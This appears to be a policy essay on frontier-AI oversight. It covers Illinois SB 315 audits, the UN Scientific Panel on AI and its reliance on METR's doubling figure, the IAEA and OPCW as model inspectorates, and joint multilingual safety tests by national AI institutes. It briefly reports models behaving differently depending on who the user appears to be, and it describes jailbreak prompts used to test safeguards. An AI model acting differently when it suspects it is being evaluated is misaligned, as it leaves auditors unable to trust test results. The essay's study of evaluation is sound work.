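Paying for regular audits through a levy, with auditors chosen independently, looks like the best of these options because no developer can withhold payment or pick a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, since there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

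### Would audits become a box-ticking exercise?

A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". Inspectors have found this problem in financial auditing even after Enron. SB 315 also gives developers a reason to promise little, and vaguely, because they can be fined for breaking their frameworks.

The law limits this in two ways. The framework must cover all ten subjects, and a developer that makes a material change must publish it with a justification within 30 days, so critics and customers would see if a company weakened its promises before an audit. But neither rule forces a company to set a demanding threshold, which is a good reason to add public standards like those Fathom proposes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, wants audits that can change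 how companies behave (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). SB 315 requires auditors to recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but developers don't have to follow the recommendations.

### Cost, leaks and missing standards

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies that SB 315 covers. At $1.3 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest of them about 0.27% of its revenue, and the others far less. The revenue threshold protects small start-ups, but it also means that a company could build a very capable model without earning enough to need an audit. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling products.

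Leaks are a more serious concern. AI Directory reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill partly because companies might have to share sensitive information. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls, and SB 315 allows similar controls. The risk is greater when a few auditors work for several competing developers, because they could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

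Strict controls also make audits worse. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare documents or defend a finding later. Testing on the developer's premises could also affect the results. Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious with employees of AI companies. Developers could reduce these problems by giving auditors secure laptops and letting them keep their notes in a locked room on site.

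SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI. AEF-1 covers the terms of an evaluation more than its content, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company.

Audits should start before there is full agreement on standards, because auditors need real cases to learn what a good standard should contain. Auditors must describe their methods in each report, so other auditors and researchers can compare them. The state agency must also report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to the law. The first audits will probably vary in quality, so readers should trust a clean report from 2028 less than one from an auditor whose work an outside body has inspected.

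## The UN Scientific Panel on AI: why diplomatic bodies do not test models

Illinois can require audits because it can fine the companies that skip them. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and no institute that could test the models their citizens use. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to report to every government. The panel's 40 experts review AI research but don't test models themselves.

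### Mandate, members and money

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), tasks it with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. It may inform policy but may not recommend policies. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

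More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

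Members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere. In the three months after its first meeting in March, the panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. If a typical member attended all three days in person and 20 of the online meetings, at 90 minutes each, that would be about 54 hours, or seven working days, before any drafting. The 40 members together would have given 2,160 hours, or 54 weeks of one person's full-time work, compared with about 28 weeks for METR's assessment of Anthropic. The panel therefore has a fair amount of expert time, but it comes in short pieces from people in different time zones, and nobody can build or repair a difficult test that way.

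The panel's secretariat has 21 named people. Nine, including the coordinator, work on digital technology at UN headquarters, three are editors from the UN's university, and nine are rapporteurs from other UN bodies, such as the telecommunications and human rights agencies. They organise meetings, raise money, deal with the press and help with drafting, and none of their listed roles involves testing.

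The resolution provided no new money. It told the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund have contributed money or help in kind. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* said the panel needed predictable funding to be trusted, at a time when the UN's regular budget was under strain. Guterres opened the launch of the panel's first report by complaining about member states that pay their contributions late or only in part.

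### From the July report to Bridgetown

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May (United Nations transcript). The panel concluded that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It wrote that without independent assessment like that of medicines and aircraft, the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill.

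A week later, governments discussed the report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and has no power to make rules. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the 2027 co-chairs will also try to get governments to agree on priorities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for that year's meeting, in New York in May, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*.

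The panel has since issued thematic briefs. In the second, on 22 November, it advised countries that they could use existing AI systems, adapt openly available ones or build small systems for particular tasks (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). The panel also encouraged countries to test models in their own languages.

It published that brief the day before a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, hosted by Barbados and the UN. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes and universities attended (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include, among other things, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to develop it within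 a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

The summit's Call to Action was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips, which could one day help those countries run tests. But neither Guterres's proposal nor the Call to Action, as reported, names an organisation to carry out the evaluations.

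### Where the doubling figure came from

The panel's July report said the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The figure was widely repeated, but the panel had not measured it.

In its executive summary, the panel attributes the figure to "one study" and limits it to "certain software tasks". The chart later in the report shows METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks AI agents can do by how long those tasks take skilled people. The panel adapted the chart from Epoch AI, which had fitted its own trend lines to METR's data. METR has hosted the data since 2025, according to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's engineers and the professionals it paid to do the tasks produced the measurements.

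| Where the figure appears | Doubling time | What is doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | About seven months | Length of software tasks an agent completes half the time |
| METR's revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | The same |
| Epoch AI's chart of METR's data | 6.6 months, then 4.6 months from October 2024 | The same |
| The panel's executive summary | Four to seven months | Length of "certain software tasks" |
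| Reuters | Four to seven months | AI's "task complexity" |

The panel reported the number fairly but left out some detail. "Four to seven months" looks like a margin of error around one estimate, but the range mostly reflects different periods and sets of tasks. The gap between the two rates matters a great deal for government planning. An agent that can do an eight-hour task today would be able to do one of about 26 hours in a year if task length doubles every seven months, and one of 64 hours if it doubles every four. The executive summary also omits METR's warning, from May, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

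Earlier in 2026, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, cited a study with a seven-month doubling time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The description matches METR's work. A minister who read both reports might mistake a single measurement for independent results from two scientific bodies.

By contrast, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute draws on the institute's own measurements. It found in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Because the tasks and testers were different from METR's, this result supports the general claim of fast exponential growth in a way that another summary of METR's data could not.

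The UN's publicity blurred the distinction between reviewing research and verifying it. In a press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, who co-ordinates the secretariat, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". The panel's independent experts did a useful service by judging which research to trust, but to verify METR's figure, somebody would have to time people on the tasks and run the agents again.

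### The panel's ties to industry and funders

The panel doesn't run tests, but it still decides whose tests to believe, so its members' interests matter. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that the panel can be insulated from the industry, although governments broadly agreed that it should be.

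A week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They complained that the panel had named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and that it had published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence. Virginia Dignum had herself served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

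They also objected that the panel warns against relying on developers' evidence and then relies on it. Their example, the doubling time, is weak because METR refuses AI companies' money. The panel's section on hacking is a better example. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a critic's blog post, points out that the section's account of Claude Mythos Preview cites two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme. Epoch AI's more careful review of the same model came out in June, after the panel's cutoff date for figures.

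In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British news site Byline Times on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. It had previously said publicly that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest, and that this helps to keep the panel impartial. The resolution requires disclosure at nomination and afterwards, but does not require the UN to publish what members disclose.

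Acknowledging a conflict of interest is better than denying it, but it doesn't tell readers which findings the conflict might affect. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing a declaration for each member, as the European Medicines Agency already does, and creating a standing committee that could exclude members from particular decisions. Pooled funding would also weaken the link between a donor and a report. These steps would cost little, and the panel could take some of them without asking the General Assembly.

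### The argument that diplomatic bodies cannot test

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to analyse models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not its role. The panel could not have done the job itself either, for reasons that several people have given separately. Together they make this argument:

1. Testing frontier models takes permanent technical staff, computing power and secure premises.
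2. It takes access that companies or states have to grant.
3. The results have to come within weeks, in words that nobody has negotiated.
4. Diplomatic bodies are built for representation and consensus, and lack all of these things.
5. Diplomatic bodies therefore cannot test frontier models.

The panel wrote that realistic tests, in which an agent carries out a task, cost more to build than quizzes, and that few organisations have invested enough in them. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The British institute's accidents in 2026 showed why secure premises matter.

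The panel noted that outsiders can examine the inside of a closed model only if its developer gives trusted evaluators access. Ressa put access for independent measurement first when a reporter asked what would fill the gaps in the evidence. The General Assembly gave the panel no right to demand a model or a document from anyone.

Much of the argument about speed comes from Oweke. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years to complete each round of assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three. Governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. Before the AI panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that it report every six months, with extra reports when events required. The General Assembly chose one report a year, with optional briefs.

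The AI panel is faster and more independent than this comparison suggests. It can write a report in six weeks, which is fast enough for some purposes. Governments do not approve its text, and the UN says it does not review the findings. Bengio said at the launch that people who had watched governments haggle over the IPCC's summaries had advised keeping science cleanly separate from policy.

But its members still negotiate with each other. Ressa said that a group of 40 scientists moves towards the centre, and called the report "the minimum we all agree on". Seeking consensus is a sensible way to summarise research on which experts disagree, but a poor way to report a test. If a model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, the result is three out of ten, even if some members find it alarming and others doubt it means much.

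The claim about representation also comes mainly from Oweke, who took part in UN negotiations on AI. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over how the panel was run, and richer countries strongly opposed this. They could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures. Choosing members by region, gender and discipline has benefits, but it would not be a suitable way to staff a hacking laboratory.

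The first three premises are sound, and the fourth describes the AI panel well. The conclusion follows only if the fourth is true of diplomatic bodies in general, but two such bodies have run inspections and used laboratories for decades.

### Two diplomatic bodies that inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has about 180 member states, 35 of which sit on its governing board. It employs about 2,500 people. About 275 of them are inspectors, who visit nuclear sites to count and measure uranium and plutonium, take samples, and maintain cameras and seals. The agency analyses some samples in its own laboratories near Vienna and sends others to approved laboratories in its member states. This work, called safeguards, costs roughly €150 million a year from the regular budget, plus voluntary contributions.

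The IAEA's inspectors get in because states have signed treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA carried out its first inspections in 1962, but for decades its inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme that earlier inspections had missed. In 1997 states agreed on the Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and access to more places. About 140 countries have since brought such an agreement into force.

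The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is smaller. It has 193 member states, about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. In 2023 its inspectors finished verifying the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared. They also inspect private chemical plants, under rules that protect the owners' trade secrets. Those rules are a useful precedent for evaluating AI companies, which also cite trade secrets as a reason to limit what evaluators may see or publish.

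The OPCW can also work fast. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW for help, and it sent a team to collect samples. Approved laboratories analysed them separately, and member states did not negotiate the results. On 12 April, less than four weeks after the team arrived, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent.

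| | UN AI panel | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 unpaid experts and a secretariat of 21 | About 275 inspectors, with technical and support staff | About 500 staff, including inspectors |
| Annual money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Roughly €150 million, plus voluntary contributions | Roughly €80 million |
| Right of access | None | Agreements under a treaty | A convention that binds 193 states |
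| Laboratories | None | Its own and approved national ones | Its own and approved national ones |
| Build-up | First met in March 2026 | Inspections since 1962, wider powers from 1997 | Convention signed in 1993, inspections from 1997 |

Diplomats argue bitterly over politics in both organisations, but those arguments are kept mostly separate from the measurements. Permanent staff collect the samples and write the technical reports, and governments then decide what to do about them, by vote if necessary. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. A unanimity rule would have blocked that decision without changing the inspectors' findings.

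### What survives of the argument

The two inspectorates show that an international body can acquire staff, laboratories, legal access and the ability to report quickly. The argument therefore applies only to diplomatic bodies as governments have set them up for AI. The UN panel doesn't test models because governments asked it to summarise research, gave it no power to do anything else, and paid for little more than meetings.

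Money would not be the main obstacle to an international testing body. The annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is about $95 million, slightly more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress estimated for a full American testing centre. Even twice the larger sum, shared among 193 countries, would average less than $1 million each.

Time is a more serious problem. Countries negotiated over chemical weapons for more than a decade before they signed the convention in 1993. A preparatory commission then spent four years hiring and training inspectors and writing procedures, until enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect. If an AI treaty were signed tomorrow and needed the same four years, the length of task that AI agents can handle would double about 11 times before the first inspection, at the recent rate measured by METR. The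 staff would therefore have to start work under a temporary arrangement, well before the treaty took effect.

An AI inspectorate would also need something definite to look for. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect the diversion of that much fresh plutonium within a month. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent threshold for dangerous capability in an AI model. Inspectors could still test models and publish the results, but they would have trouble declaring that a country or company had broken the rules.

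Access would depend on a few governments. The panel found that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. A treaty without both countries would leave out most frontier developers. Countries that sign can still shut inspectors out later. Iran did so in July 2025, when it suspended co-operation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The British institute's loss of access in September suggests that a similar dispute could easily arise over AI, even between allies.

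A body with staff from every region would also have to test AI models for skills that no government wants to spread, such as designing a virus. The IAEA has a similar problem, because some of its staff could learn things that would help their own countries build a bomb, so it restricts who may see the most sensitive material. An AI body could do the same, but the staff with access to that material would then be less representative than the staff as a whole.

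These difficulties make a treaty body hard to design but do not prove it impossible. For the next few years, though, organisations that already have staff will have to run the tests. National institutes have tried to run some of them jointly.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch an international network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

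The network is not a treaty body and has no inspectors. Its members lend their own technical staff for each exercise, which avoids the shortage of permanent staff that limits the UN panel. The members had run three joint exercises by the summer of 2025.

| Exercise | Who led it | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, the UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, made-up answers about a given text, and skill in several languages |
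| Early 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, and the UK for hacking | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out hacking tasks |

Of the joint exercises, the one in early 2025 did the most work that a single institute would have found hard to do alone. It tested models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, on subjects from privacy to violent crime, and checked whether the models refused harmful requests. Some of the prompts were attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. A second AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language reviewed them.

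The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, though the difference varied with the language and the type of harm. The models were least reliable at resisting attempts to trick them. These findings are consistent with the UN panel's conclusion, drawn from other research, that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text.

Much of what the institutes learned concerned the difficulty of running the same test in different places. In the first exercise, small differences in method changed the scores, even though everyone was testing the same model. In the second, translation caused problems. A question about tax fraud can be translated word for word and still mention a tax that doesn't exist in the country concerned, so a strange answer may be due more to the question than to the model. The AI judge was also less reliable in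 some languages than others, and human reviewers needed clearer instructions about what counted as a refusal. By the third exercise, the institutes had decided to focus on how to test agents and to treat the models' scores as secondary.

These results are useful, and a body that only reads research could not have produced them. They show that the network's institutes can agree on a method. But the network has yet to show that they can do the hardest part, which is to jointly test an unreleased model from a leading American or Chinese company and report in time to affect its release. The models in these exercises, Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma, had all been out for months and were available to download, so the institutes needed no developer's permission to test them. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the next two.

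The framework that Guterres wants could build on this work. Governments might agree on common methods and on who may see which results, and leave the tests to national institutes, much as the IAEA and OPCW use approved national laboratories. This would be much quicker to set up than a new inspectorate, although countries without an institute would have to trust the ones that had tested a model. The OPCW addresses this concern by sending samples to more than one laboratory and requiring the laboratories to pass regular proficiency tests.

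### What diplomatic bodies do supply

No group of testing institutes can speak for the countries outside it. At this year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI. If Britain and the United States declared a Chinese model dangerous, many of those governments would wonder about the two countries' motives. They would find it harder to dismiss the same conclusion from a group that included experts from China, Russia, Iran and a dozen developing countries.

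The strongest case for the panel's slow search for agreement is that its report gives officials everywhere the same account of what is known and what isn't, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. Ressa said that avoiding recommendations makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". An official in a small ministry who has nobody to read a hundred technical papers can start with the report. It would be even more useful if the panel stated who had measured each important figure and where its members disagreed, as Tucker and colleagues suggest.

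Small countries also raise questions that the leading developers' home governments have less reason to ask. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that models should be sold only on condition that a country can cut off its access to them in an emergency. She agreed that a company should have to pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded a call by the Finnish and Norwegian leaders for control of frontier models (Telecompaper's *Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*). A testing institute could test whether a cut-off mechanism works, but it has no authority to make anyone install one.

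These countries know about failures that outside testers would probably miss. In its July report, the panel describes mistakes in Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and patients who had received intravenous antibiotics were told they had been given intravenous insecticides. A laboratory in London or Berkeley could easily run a test for such errors, but a Tigrinya speaker would have to write it first.
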